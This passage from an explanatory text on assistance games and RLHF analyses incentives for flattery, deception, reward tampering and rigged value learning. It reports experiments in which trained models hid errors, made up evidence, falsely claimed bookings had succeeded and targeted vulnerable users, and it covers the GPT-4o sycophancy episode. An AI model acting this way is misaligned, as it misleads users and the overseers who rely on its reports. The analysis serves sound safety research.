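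Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small grid of rocks and diamonds. The designers want the agent to collect diamonds, but its reward function initially favours rocks. If the agent visits the user, the user corrects the reward function. Other squares let the agent edit the reward function. The best policy for an ordinary reward maximizer is to edit the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collect both. A Bayesian agent that knows the user's correction is trustworthy goes to the user as soon as possible and then collects diamonds. If the grid also contained an untrustworthy source of corrections, the agent would not update on those corrections.

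### Four conditions

The argument works only if four things are true:

- The human model includes the assistant's own effect on ratings. In the two-plan example, the assistant has to know that flattery gets a thumbs-up from almost everyone. If it treats a flattered thumbs-up like a plain one, it expects to be right 85% of the time however it asks, but after flattery it is right only 50% of the time. (See "What if the assistant's model of the person is wrong?")
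- The assistant uses the same model to plan and to learn. The predictions it uses to choose an action must match the ones it uses to interpret the feedback. (See "When can a system steer what it learns about its own goal?")
- θ does not change. If the flattery makes a user who wanted B want A, the assistant can raise its return by changing the user. (See "What if the assistant can change what the person wants?")
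- The return really does depend on θ. No one can observe θ directly, so a developer who trains an assistant has to put something else in its place, and that might be a rating. (See "Can assistants be trained this way, and what does the training reward?")

The human model is hard to get right because the assistant can't learn it from data alone. Everitt and colleagues point out that nothing in the assistant's experience shows which feedback goes with which θ, so the designer has to specify the connection. The rule in the train example doesn't describe feedback that the assistant has tampered with.

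Breaking the condition about planning and learning can fully restore the incentive to seek approval. In the version of the example where A is worth 2, suppose the assistant knows when it plans that flattery gets a thumbs-up 95% of the time, but interprets the reply as if it had asked plainly. It now expects its belief in A to average 0.78 after flattering, although that belief is currently 0.5. It calculates that flattery is worth 0.95 × 1.64 + 0.05 × 0.89, or about 1.6, compared with 1.3 for asking plainly. It therefore flatters, and its true average return is about 0.98.

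*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* gives a starker example, in which a chess-playing agent can tamper with its own reward sensor. The agent thinks there is a two-thirds chance that losing is worth −1 and a one-third chance that it is worth +1. It can reach a neutral position worth 0 under both views, or it can lose on purpose and set the sensor to read +1. When planning, it correctly predicts that the sensor will read +1, but when learning, it treats that reading as genuine, which would prove that losing is good. It therefore values losing at +1 and loses on purpose.

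Everitt and Hutter prove that such an agent assigns every action the same value as an ordinary reward maximizer does, even though it is formally trying to satisfy an unknown utility function. They propose allowing only actions for which the two sets of predictions agree. Under that rule, losing is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position. Their proof covers only an agent that takes one action and receives one reward.

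### Approval, deception and influence

The argument gives much stronger support to the claim that a Bayesian assistant has no reason to want approval for itself than to the claims that it has no reason to deceive or influence people, though the three are easily confused.

The claim about approval needs the fewest assumptions. If the return depends on θ and ratings have no side effects, a thumbs-up has no value to the assistant beyond the information it provides. This holds even if the assistant's model of the human is inaccurate. But the claim is only about what the assistant values, and the chess agent shows that an assistant can act as if it valued approval for its own sake even when it doesn't.

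The assistant will still seek approval when approval is informative. In the two-plan example, it shows the user plan A because the reply will help it choose. This is harmless because a thumbs-up is useful only if the user might have withheld it, so the assistant gains nothing by making one certain. A thumbs-down is slightly more useful in this example, since it leaves the assistant 89% sure which plan to carry out, compared with 82% after a thumbs-up.

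The argument that such an assistant won't deceive people is weaker than the argument that it won't seek approval. *AssistanceZero* states that assistance games remove incentives for deception because the assistant isn't scored on feedback. That is a good reason to think the assistant won't deceive people to get better ratings, but it might still deceive them to give them what they want.

Suppose the assistant is already sure that the user wants B, but the user wrongly believes that B is over budget and is about to reject it. The assistant could go through the costs with them, or it could falsely claim that the price has just dropped. The lie is quicker, so it gets the higher return if θ gives no weight to being told the truth. The four-step argument doesn't rule out this lie, because it is about how the assistant learns θ, and here the assistant has nothing left to learn.

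Emmons and colleagues call withholding information "interference" rather than "deception" because a person who knows the assistant's policy can allow for what it may be hiding. That person will be more uncertain, but their beliefs will still be calibrated, meaning that things they consider 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. This does little to protect ordinary users, who rarely know an assistant's policy in enough detail to make that allowance.

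*AssistanceZero* makes a weaker claim about chatbots. It suggests training a language model with a simulated user and having a second language model judge whether the assistant completed the task. It says there would be "less incentive for deception", since fooling the simulated user would not fool the judge. This argument depends on the judge being hard to fool.

The argument gives the least support to the claim that the assistant has no reason to influence people. It shows that the assistant can't gain by pushing its own beliefs towards a convenient answer, but the assistant could still pressure the user for a clearer one. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates the user about their preferences, and note that Armstrong and colleagues' result doesn't rule this out either. An uninfluenceable learner can't choose what it will learn on average, but it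 can still try to learn it faster by undesirable means.

In the two-plan example, suppose that questioning the user for an hour would raise the assistant's chance of picking the right plan from 85% to 99%. If getting the right kitchen is worth 1 to the user, the improvement is worth 0.14, so the assistant will ask the questions unless it expects the user to dislike the hour by more than that. Most people would, but the assistant will hold back only if its candidates for θ include how much people dislike being questioned for an hour.

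## Does ordinary training on human ratings already treat them as evidence?

Ordinary training partly treats human ratings as evidence. RLHF, a standard way to train chatbots, starts by fitting a reward model to people's choices. This is the kind of inference a Bayesian assistant does, and Emmons and colleagues describe RLHF as one way of solving an assistance game. But developers then train the policy on the finished estimate alone, with no record of how reliable it is or what the raters could see.

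### Estimating what raters prefer

When a rater compares two answers to the same prompt, developers assume that the choice follows this formula:

P(a preferred to b) = exp r(a) / (exp r(a) + exp r(b))

Here r(a) is the hidden worth of answer a. This is the human model from the train example, with β equal to 1 and two possible actions, picking a and picking b. If the answers are equally good, each has a 50% chance of being picked. If a is better by 1, raters pick it 73% of the time, and if it is better by 3, they pick it 95% of the time.

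The formula also works in reverse. If 73 out of 100 raters prefer a to b, the best estimate is that r(a) exceeds r(b) by about 1. Only differences matter, because adding 5 to the worth of every answer changes none of the probabilities. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) explain in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that unlimited comparisons would be enough to determine the best policy if the raters see everything and choose as the formula predicts.

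Real data rarely contains the same pair of answers a hundred times, so developers train a neural network to generalize. The network takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a number. Training adjusts it to make the raters' choices as probable as possible under the formula, a standard statistical method called maximum likelihood. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) includes an extra term that discourages some settings of the network, which works roughly like a prior.

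So the reward model comes from a hidden quantity, a model of the human rater, and something like a prior. A Bayesian would assign a probability to each candidate r, whereas maximum likelihood keeps only the one that fits best.

### Maximizing the estimate

Developers then train the policy π to make this quantity as large as possible:

average of r(x, y) − λ × D(π, π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y is the policy's answer and π₀ is the starting model. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from the starting model's, and λ sets how much that drift costs. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, give the well-known solution:

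π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / λ)

Suppose that the starting model, asked when the bridge opened, guesses confidently 20% of the time and otherwise admits that it does not know. Suppose also that the reward model scores a guess 1 point above an admission because the raters could not check dates. The best policy then guesses about 40% of the time if λ is 1 and about 93% of the time if λ is 0.25.

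The drift penalty limits the damage a bad estimate can do, but it holds back good changes just as much. It depends on how unusual an answer would be for the starting model, not on how much evidence there is about the answer's worth. A score based on a thousand comparisons has the same effect on the policy as the same score extrapolated from none. Hahami and colleagues point out that standard reward models provide no measure of uncertainty.

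The formula also makes the rater's choice depend on how good each answer is, but a rater can only respond to how good it looks.

Finally, RLHF doesn't reward the policy for learning what people want by asking questions. In an assistance game, a question is valuable because the answer can improve later actions ("How does an assistance game work?"). In RLHF, r is already fixed when the policy trains, so a question earns only the score the reward model gives it. Developers can collect more comparisons and repeat the process. Casper and colleagues mention choosing comparisons that the reward model is uncertain about, but they warn that the available measures of a network's confidence can be unreliable.

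### Raters who see only part of what happened

Casper and colleagues describe an early case in which raters' limited view caused a problem. Researchers used human feedback to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, but the raters saw only flat images. The hand learned to move between the raters' viewpoint and the object, which looked the same in the images as reaching for it.

Lang and colleagues developed a theory of this kind of failure. In their main example, a software agent works on a user's computer, and the rater sees only a log of the results. The agent installs some graphics drivers, which is worth 1 to the user. It can stop there or go on to install CUDA, a toolkit for computing on graphics cards. Success adds 10 to that value, and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also use a command that keeps error messages out of the log, but then a failure subtracts another 1 because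 the user dislikes hidden errors.

A successful CUDA installation shows up in the log whether or not the agent hides errors. If the log contains nothing about CUDA, the agent may have stopped after the drivers, or it may have failed and hidden the errors. Suppose the rater thinks these are equally likely and that the installation works half the time.

| Policy | True average worth | Average worth as it looks to the rater |
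|---|---|---|
| Install CUDA and log any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide any errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Stop after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 |

A visible failure is worth 1 − 5 = −4. A hidden failure is worth −5, but the rater sees only a silent log and values it at −2, the average of 1 and −5. Hiding errors therefore looks better than reporting them, so RLHF trains the agent to hide them. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the trained policy looks better than the best policy because it leads the rater to overestimate its results by more on average.

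The rater's belief about a silent log is wrong for this agent, which never stops early, though it would be reasonable if some agents stopped early and others hid their errors. A rater who reasoned perfectly and knew the agent's policy would know that a silent log meant a hidden failure, so RLHF would have no wrong impression to reward.

The rater can also be too suspicious. Suppose the installation works only 10% of the time, and the rater is 90% sure that a silent log conceals a failure. The best policy is to stop after the drivers, which is worth 1, but the rater, seeing a silent log, values it at 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−5) = −4.4. Trying the installation and logging the errors is worth −2.5, and the rater values it correctly, so RLHF trains the agent to attempt an installation that will very likely fail. This is overjustification, in which the policy gives up real value so that the rater underestimates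 it less. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends a weekly hour with an advisor going through last week's work in great detail, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

They prove that whenever RLHF prefers a worse policy to the best one because of what raters cannot see, the worse policy must show at least one of these two failures. How good a policy looks equals its true worth, plus the average amount by which raters overestimate it, minus the average amount by which they underestimate it. So if a policy is worse than the best one but looks better, raters must on average overestimate it more or underestimate it less. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log.

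Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes unlimited data. Direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same problem.

Lang and colleagues also gave the reward learner a correct model of what the rater sees and believes. In four small simulated cases where ordinary RLHF chose a bad policy, the corrected method found the best policy in three, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the agent still hid its errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not errors would have been hidden, so only the average value of the two kinds of success can be inferred from the rater's choices. A reward function can therefore give an enormous value to succeeding with errors hidden and still fit the data perfectly.

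No method can resolve this from the comparisons alone, but a Bayesian assistant would keep several candidate reward functions and could ask the user about hidden errors before choosing.

Using the correction with real people would be much harder, since someone would have to specify what each rater concludes from each log. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in that specification cause only small errors in the estimated reward, but only where the comparisons would determine the reward if the specification were exact.

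### Experiments from 2024

Two experiments from 2024 tested whether training on feedback produces this behavior in language models. Both used models that are small by current standards, so the experiments are better evidence of how the problem arises than of how common it is today.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained 7-billion-parameter models either to answer questions about a long passage and argue for their answers, or to write short programs. They then asked people to judge the models' work from before and after RLHF. For the reading task, 35 people had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For the programming task, 10 experienced student programmers had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The researchers paid more for correct judgements.

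RLHF increased the share of answers that people approved by between 6 and 14 percentage points but barely increased the share that were correct. The clearest results come from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training:

| Task and training reward | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, with a reward model fitted to judgements on the same task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
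| Reading, with a reward model fitted to general chatbot comparisons | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, with a reward for passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The judges used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after RLHF, and after RLHF they spent slightly longer on the programs than before, so they were not putting in less effort. The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and made up more convincing evidence. Their incorrect programs were harder to read and often passed every test that a judge wrote.

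The programming reward was a stand-in for human judgement, because the researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model. They chose it after finding in a pilot study that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests. The reward matched the judges' verdicts better than true correctness did, with a correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.49. Such a reward favors a program that passes two simple tests and fails the rest.

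When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, the models' answers improved and their mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests that the reward was the cause, rather than reinforcement learning in general. RLHF also made human approval worse evidence of correctness. Before RLHF, approval was a fairly useful sign that a program worked, but afterwards people approved nearly half of the incorrect programs.

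Williams and Carroll trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, without a reward model. Other language models played the users. In one of their four settings, the model tried to book a trip with a tool that returned an error the user couldn't see. Admitting the error tended to get a thumbs-down. Over a few rounds of training, the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through or to discourage the user from taking the trip, for example by raising doubts about the weather. The false claim is another case of deceptive inflation, since the rating depends on a result that the user can't check.

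Two attempted fixes worked poorly. When a second language model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded but got better at talking users out of booking. Mixing in safety training data did little to reduce harmful behavior in a therapy setting, even when it made up three quarters of the total. It did improve scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, so the model appeared safer than it was.

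In the therapy setting, the model also learned to target the few vulnerable users, whom it identified from descriptions of their character. Paid raters are harder to target, because a model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate it. Williams and Carroll therefore expect ratings from users to be easier to exploit than ratings from paid raters. However, their experiments had no real users, and they concede that one setting unrealistically assumed that people who followed harmful advice would have a good experience and then rate the conversation highly.

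### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because the updated model flattered users. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided the model was not behaving as intended and had changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model update that flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

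OpenAI called this an early assessment, and it published no experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings. It also said that the model's memory of past conversations made flattery worse in some cases. So OpenAI partly blamed user ratings, but its account doesn't establish how much of the flattery they caused.

The ratings also influenced the decision to release the update. Before a launch, OpenAI tests the new model on a small group of users and looks at their ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and how much they use it. These users liked the update. Some expert testers had said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and relied on the users' response. If training makes a model better at winning thumbs-up, the model will tend to pass a release test that counts thumbs-up, whether or not its answers have improved.

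OpenAI concluded that it had a responsibility to "interpret that feedback correctly". This is close to treating ratings as evidence, though the staff do the interpreting rather than the model. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post about the same episode, said that the update focused too much on short-term feedback and that the company would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. A single compliment is less likely to produce long-term satisfaction, but a system trained to maximize it still has an incentive to change what satisfies people ("What if the assistant can change what the person wants?").

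### Putting the uncertainty back

Researchers have tried to restore some of the uncertainty that ordinary RLHF discards. They usually train several reward models on the same task, called an ensemble, and compare their scores. If the scores for an answer are similar, the data probably supports them, but if they differ, each is partly a guess.

A policy can exploit those guesses. Training searches a huge number of possible answers and favors the highest-scoring ones, including those scored too high by mistake. Hahami and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Gao and others as the standard demonstration. As training went on, the reward model's score diverged from the score given by a stronger model that stood in for real quality.

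The remedy is pessimism, which lowers the score of an answer when the reward models disagree about it. Coste and others proposed three rules for combining the scores in 2024: take the average, take the lowest, or take the average and subtract some multiple of the variance. Hahami and colleagues show that all three are special cases or approximations of one formula:

adjusted score = −λ × log(average of exp(−r / λ))

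The formula comes from imagining an opponent who can shift the probabilities towards lower scores but is penalized more the further they move from the original estimate. It gives roughly the average score when λ is very large, because the opponent can hardly move the probabilities, and roughly the lowest score when λ is close to zero, because the opponent can move them almost freely. If the scores follow a bell curve, the formula gives the average minus variance/(2λ).

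Suppose that ten reward models score a surprising answer. Eight give it 2, and two give it −2. All ten give an ordinary answer 0.5. With λ = 1, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Surprising answer | Ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Average minus half the variance | −0.08 | 0.5 |
| Full formula | −0.46 | 0.5 |
| Lowest score | −2 | 0.5 |

Only the average favors the surprising answer. However, subtracting the variance can lower a score too much. With λ = 0.25, it gives the surprising answer −3.92, which is lower than the score from any of the ten models.

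Hahami and colleagues suggest using the same λ as the drift penalty so developers have one less number to tune, though they acknowledge that the two serve different purposes. Their paper is purely theoretical. They also note that ensembles in practice have only three to ten members, and that a variance estimate from five members has a typical error of about 71%.

Pessimism doesn't follow from treating feedback as evidence. A Bayesian assistant that can't learn anything more acts on its average estimate, as the assistant in the office-supplies game did. Hahami and colleagues' own Bayesian derivation, which makes a different assumption about how reward translates into good behavior, raises the score of uncertain answers. The case for pessimism is that the reward models' probabilities may be wrong, and a policy trained against them will tend to find errors that raise its score.

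Ensembles can't detect a mistake that all the raters share. Suppose ten reward models are trained on comparisons from people who couldn't check bridge dates. All ten will score a confident guess highly, because the raters chose confident guesses. If the average score is 1 and the variance is 0.01, the variance rule with λ = 1 lowers the score by only 0.005. Collecting more comparisons from the same raters would make the models agree even more closely.

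The penalty could even increase the guess's lead if admissions of ignorance were rare in the comparisons, because the reward models might then disagree about how to score them. An admission with an average score of 0 and a variance of 0.4 would drop to −0.2, and the guess's lead would grow from 1 to about 1.2.

Disagreement between reward models measures uncertainty about which answer raters would pick. A Bayesian assistant also needs to track its uncertainty about what they want, given what they could see. The standard comparison formula has no term for whether a rater could check the date, and in the first bridge example that determined how much a thumbs-up revealed.

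Showing raters more information would help with some of this, and Casper and colleagues class limited information as a problem that RLHF's developers could reasonably address. They class two related problems as fundamental, meaning that only a method other than RLHF could fully solve them: people can be misled, and people can't judge difficult work well even with full information and plenty of time. They cite a 2022 study by Saunders and others, in which people checking a model's summaries had unlimited time and still missed more than half of the critical errors.

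## When can a system steer what it learns about its own goal?

In RLHF, developers finish the reward model before they train the policy on it, so the policy can't change the standard it has to meet. An assistant that learns what its user wants while it works may be able to change its standard, because its actions shape the feedback it learns from. Armstrong and colleagues worked out when such an assistant has a reason to steer its learning towards an easier goal. Their framework is broader than an assistance game because it also covers assistants that update their goals by rules other than Bayes'.

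### Learning processes

The agent takes a fixed number of actions and receives one observation after each. Its history h records all its actions and observations, and a reward function R assigns a number to each complete history. A learning process is any rule that assigns a probability to each reward function given a complete history, written P(R | h). Examples include Bayes' rule with a model of the human, "treat the user's last message as the goal", and a rule that lets the agent write its own goal on a piece of paper and read it back.

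The agent picks the policy with the highest value:

Σ_h P(h | policy) × Σ_R P(R | h) × R(h)

The agent calculates this by going through every way things could turn out, finding the goals it would hold at the end of each, and scoring the whole history by those goals. The policy affects both what happens and which goal the agent uses to score it. *Reward function learning the learning process* points out the awkward result that such an agent needs the whole episode to assess any single action.

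A learning process is uninfluenceable if the right goal is a fact about the environment, which the agent can discover but not change:

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

Here μ is a candidate environment, a complete description of how the world would respond to anything the agent did. P(R | μ) is the probability that R is the right goal in that environment, and it does not depend on the agent's actions. P(μ | h) comes from ordinary Bayesian updating about which environment the agent is in.

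A learning process is unriggable if nothing the agent does from now on can change the average reward function it expects to end up with, where each candidate is weighted by its probability. Otherwise, the process is riggable. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, for the same reason that the assistant's expected future belief equals its current belief.

### The banker and the doctor

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the three properties with a child choosing between banking and medicine. The child asks one parent and adopts the answer as their goal. Banking is easier to do well in, so a child whose goal is banking gets a reward of 10 and a child whose goal is medicine gets 1. The learning rule is always the same, and which property it has depends on what the child believes about the parents.

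| What the child believes | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent's answer is a separate 50–50 chance | 50% | 50% | Unriggable, but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

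If the parents agree on which career their child should choose, their shared view is a fact about the world, and the child can learn it by asking either of them. If the child knows that the parents disagree and what each would say, the child can choose a career by choosing whom to ask. The child asks the mother because her answer leads to a reward of 10 rather than 1. Armstrong and colleagues remark that this is not really learning.

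When the parents answer separately, the child can't make "banker" more likely, so the process is unriggable. But the right career still isn't a fact about the world. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". A child who hears "banker" from the mother becomes certain of banking, so banking must be the right goal in every world that is still possible, including this one. By the same reasoning, a child who hears "doctor" from the father must be in a world where medicine is the right goal, and this could be that same world. Banking and medicine can't both be the right goal in one world, so no assignment of goals to worlds produces this rule.

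### Losing at chess on purpose

An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In another example from the same paper, an agent is about to play chess, and a coin toss decides its side. On heads it plays white and gets a reward of 1 if white wins. On tails it plays black and gets a reward of 1 if white doesn't win. Before the toss, the agent can take an action that swaps the two rewards but not the sides.

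The agent has a 50% chance of ending up with the reward for a white win whether or not it swaps, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap, the agent gets its reward when white fails to win if it plays white, and when white wins if it plays black. Losing a game on purpose is far easier than winning one, so the agent swaps. Unriggability limits how often the agent ends up with each goal, but the agent can still arrange to have each goal when that goal is easy to achieve.

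Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one that gives the same average reward function after every history and therefore leads to the same best behaviour. However, the new process may need stranger goals and a larger set of possible worlds.

For the child whose parents answer separately, the construction bases the right goal on what both parents would say. If both would say "banker", the goal is 1.5 times the banker reward minus 0.5 times the doctor reward. If both would say "doctor", the weights are swapped, and if they would disagree, the goal is half of each reward. A child who hears "banker" from the mother can't tell whether the father agrees, so the child averages the two possible goals. The banker weights, 1.5 and 0.5, average to 1, and the doctor weights, -0.5 and 0.5, average to 0. So the child acts exactly as if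 following the original rule.

For the chess agent, the larger set must include worlds where the coin's result depends on whether the agent swaps the rewards. The equivalence holds, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent learns "facts" anyone meant it to learn.

### Accepting a loss under every goal

A riggable learner can choose an action that is worse under every reward it might learn. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and that asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 whichever goal the child ends up with. If the child asks the mother, it learns the banker reward and gets 10 − 1 = 9. If it asks the father, it learns the doctor reward and gets 1. The child therefore asks the mother, although asking the father would give 10 instead of 9 under the banker reward and 1 instead of 0 under the doctor reward.

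Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never accepts a certain loss of this kind. They also prove that every riggable process leads to one once suitable reward functions replace the ones it is learning about. The construction needs only two actions, x and y, that lead to different goals:

| | Score for doing x | Score for doing y |
|---|---|---|
| The goal that x leads to | 1 | 2 |
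| The goal that y leads to | −1 | 0 |

Both goals score y exactly 1 higher than x. But if the agent does x, it gets the goal that scores x at 1, and if it does y, it gets the goal that scores y at 0, so it does x.

The result means that nothing in the learning process prevents a riggable learner from throwing away reward. Whether it does so in practice depends on which goals are easy to achieve.

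### The grid experiments

Armstrong and colleagues also trained simulated agents on a version of the child's problem. The agent starts in a grid of 12 squares, with money one step to the north and a stethoscope one step to the south. The father is one step to the west and the mother two steps to the east. The money gives a reward of 10 if the goal is banking, the stethoscope gives a reward of 1 if the goal is medicine, and every turn subtracts 0.1 from the reward. The first parent the agent reaches settles its goal. Until then, the goal is half banking and half medicine.

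The experiment used Q-learning, which estimates by trial and error how much reward each action eventually leads to, with 1,000 runs for each set-up. It also trained a comparison agent whose goal is whatever the mother would say, whether or not the agent goes to her. Both agents were judged by that standard.

| What the parents will say | Ordinary learner, by its own estimate | Ordinary learner, by the mother's answer | Comparison agent |
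|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Separate 50–50 answers | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same answer, 50–50 which | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the mother will say "banker", the comparison agent walks straight to the money. The ordinary learner goes to the mother first, although it can already predict her answer, because its goal becomes banking only once she says so. Asking her lowers its reward by 0.4.

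When both parents will say "doctor", the ordinary learner avoids asking either of them. Its goal then stays half banking, so it takes the money, which it values at 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. If it asked, it would go for the stethoscope and score less than 1. Under the goal either parent would have given it, the money is worth nothing and the learner has lost 0.1.

When the parents' answers are separate, the learner asks the father because he is closer. That looks slightly better than asking the mother (5.2 against 5.0), but she would have answered differently half the time, and judged by her answer, the learner's score falls to 2.45. This result is the least convincing because the researchers chose the mother as the standard, and the ordinary learner would have lost nothing if they had chosen the father.

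The experiments used an environment of 12 squares and a learning rule written by hand, so they illustrate the theory but don't show how often trained systems behave this way.

### Flattery under a fixed rule

The two-plan example becomes riggable if a fixed rule replaces Bayes' rule. Suppose a developer decides that the assistant's goal is plan A after a thumbs-up and plan B after a thumbs-down. Plan A pays 10 if the goal is A, and plan B pays 6 if the goal is B. As before, the plain question gets a thumbs-up 55% of the time and the flattering one 95% of the time:

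Ask plainly: 0.55 × 10 + 0.45 × 6 = 8.2

Flatter: 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 6 = 9.8

Suppose plan A is worth 10 to a user who wants A, plan B is worth 6 to a user who wants B, and the wrong plan is worth nothing. The assistant flatters the user, which by its own estimate gains 1.6, but the user's average return falls from 6.9 to 4.9.

As in the earlier case where the assistant planned and learned with different predictions, the assistant gains from flattery because it knows that flattery produces thumbs-ups, while its update rule treats every thumbs-up alike. If it did not know the effect of flattery, it would expect 8.2 however it asked and would have no reason to flatter. So an assistant with a fixed update rule can seem well behaved while it predicts people badly, then start to manipulate them once it predicts them better.

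The incentive also depends on the two plans giving different rewards. If both gave a reward of 10, the process would still be riggable, but the assistant would expect 10 whatever it did, so it would have no reason either to flatter or to ask honestly.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) defines wireheading as manipulating the measurement process, as opposed to exploiting a measure that poorly captures what its designers wanted. Flattery under a fixed rule fits this definition, since the assistant measures its goal by the user's answer. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* argues that systems that learn values are particularly vulnerable to this version. Its example is a bot that controls access to the private part of a forum. The bot is rewarded for admitting users who have the right to enter, which it checks by asking for a password. As Armstrong and colleagues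 point out, such a bot has a reason to give the user the password while nominally asking for it.

### Putting the goal out of reach

Everitt and colleagues apply their causal diagrams to this problem. Steering may be worthwhile for the agent when a path runs from its action to its reward through its implemented reward function, the one the system actually uses. A diagram can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists, because an arrow means only that one thing may affect another.

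One way to make learning uninfluenceable is direct Bayesian learning, the method that assistance games use. In its causal diagram, no arrow runs from the agent's actions to the reward parameters θ, so the agent can't tamper with its reward function.

This guarantee is true by definition, because the designer drew the diagram that way. It fixes what the assistant is trying to satisfy, but doesn't ensure that the assistant's beliefs about it will be even roughly accurate. According to *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, preferences are not simply facts about the universe, so updating on what people do requires "bridging assumptions" that connect their behaviour to what they want. The guarantee takes those assumptions as given.

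For example, the developer of the two-plan assistant could turn the fixed rule into a human model in which users who want A always give a thumbs-up and users who want B never do, however the assistant asks. The assistant is now a proper Bayesian, and its learning is uninfluenceable. It expects a thumbs-up half the time whether it flatters or not, so it has no reason to flatter. But if it flatters anyway, perhaps from a habit it picked up from its training text, it will get a thumbs-up 95% of the time and each time become certain that the user wants A. The user's average return is then 4.9, the same as when the assistant flattered on purpose.

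*CIRL wireheading* describes a similar failure in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the original name for assistance games. An agent can be in either of two states, and its observations are unreliable in one of them. When the supervisor tries to leave the unreliable state, the agent's sensors report the action as an attempt to stay. In the other state, nothing the supervisor does reveals which state they prefer. The agent assumes that its observations are sound, concludes that the supervisor likes the unreliable state and stays there for good. It didn't set out to corrupt the evidence, and it ended up as badly off as if it had. ("What if the assistant's model of the person is wrong?" takes up errors like these.)

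### Are assistance games purely a learning process?

Armstrong (2016), in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, argued that inverse reinforcement learning and its cooperative version don't prevent a system from manipulating what it learns about its goal. An assistant with a loosely specified model of people could force someone to confirm, by word or action, that they want whatever is easiest to provide. His example is a robot that delivers to a person's home or office and uses more energy going to the office. If its goal is set by the person's answer when it asks where to deliver, it will make them say "home" if it can.

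Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that this would not happen to a Bayesian assistant. If the assistant updates on an answer it forced, it must not have recognised its own effect on the answer, so it had no reason to force one. He saw only two ways manipulation could arise. A designer could write the update rule directly, without modelling how preferences lead to behaviour, or could use a model in which the person's preferences depend on the assistant's actions. He didn't think anyone would do either.

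The commenter jessicata tried to reconstruct the kind of system Armstrong had in mind. In this example, an assistant thinks there is a 40% chance that a person likes heroin. Heroin is worth 5 to someone who likes it and −5 to someone who doesn't. The assistant assumes that people report their tastes correctly 80% of the time, whether or not they have had the drug. Giving the person heroin has an expected value of 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1, so the assistant doesn't give it.

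Suppose the assistant also has a separate, more accurate model of behaviour, in which anyone who has had heroin says they like it. Given that statement, its 80% rule raises the probability that the person likes heroin from 40% to 73%. The assistant therefore values giving the drug at about 2.3, and gives it. Jessicata noted that this design is inconsistent with the published work on assistance games and that, as far as they knew, nobody had recommended it.

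Armstrong replied that he meant a case in which the assistant doesn't need two conflicting models. Suppose it assumes that people always act rationally, and it correctly predicts that someone who has had heroin forced on them will take more. It can reconcile the two by concluding that the person prefers heroin if someone forces it on them. This requires only the wrong assumption about people and a set of reward functions that includes such preferences.

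Christiano and jessicata seem to be right about the definition. An assistant that plans and learns with one model, and treats preferences as already settled, has no reason to rig its learning. But Armstrong's reply describes a real hazard that the definition allows, since an assistant that is already convinced doesn't need to rig anything. The remaining disagreement was practical. Armstrong said that most proposals for learning values break the requirement that preferences come before the assistant's actions, and that he had not seen a decent Bayesian one. Christiano agreed that it is very difficult to specify how behaviour relates to preferences, but he thought people working on the method believed they could do it well enough. Neither side had an implemented system to point to.

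### Counterfactual learning

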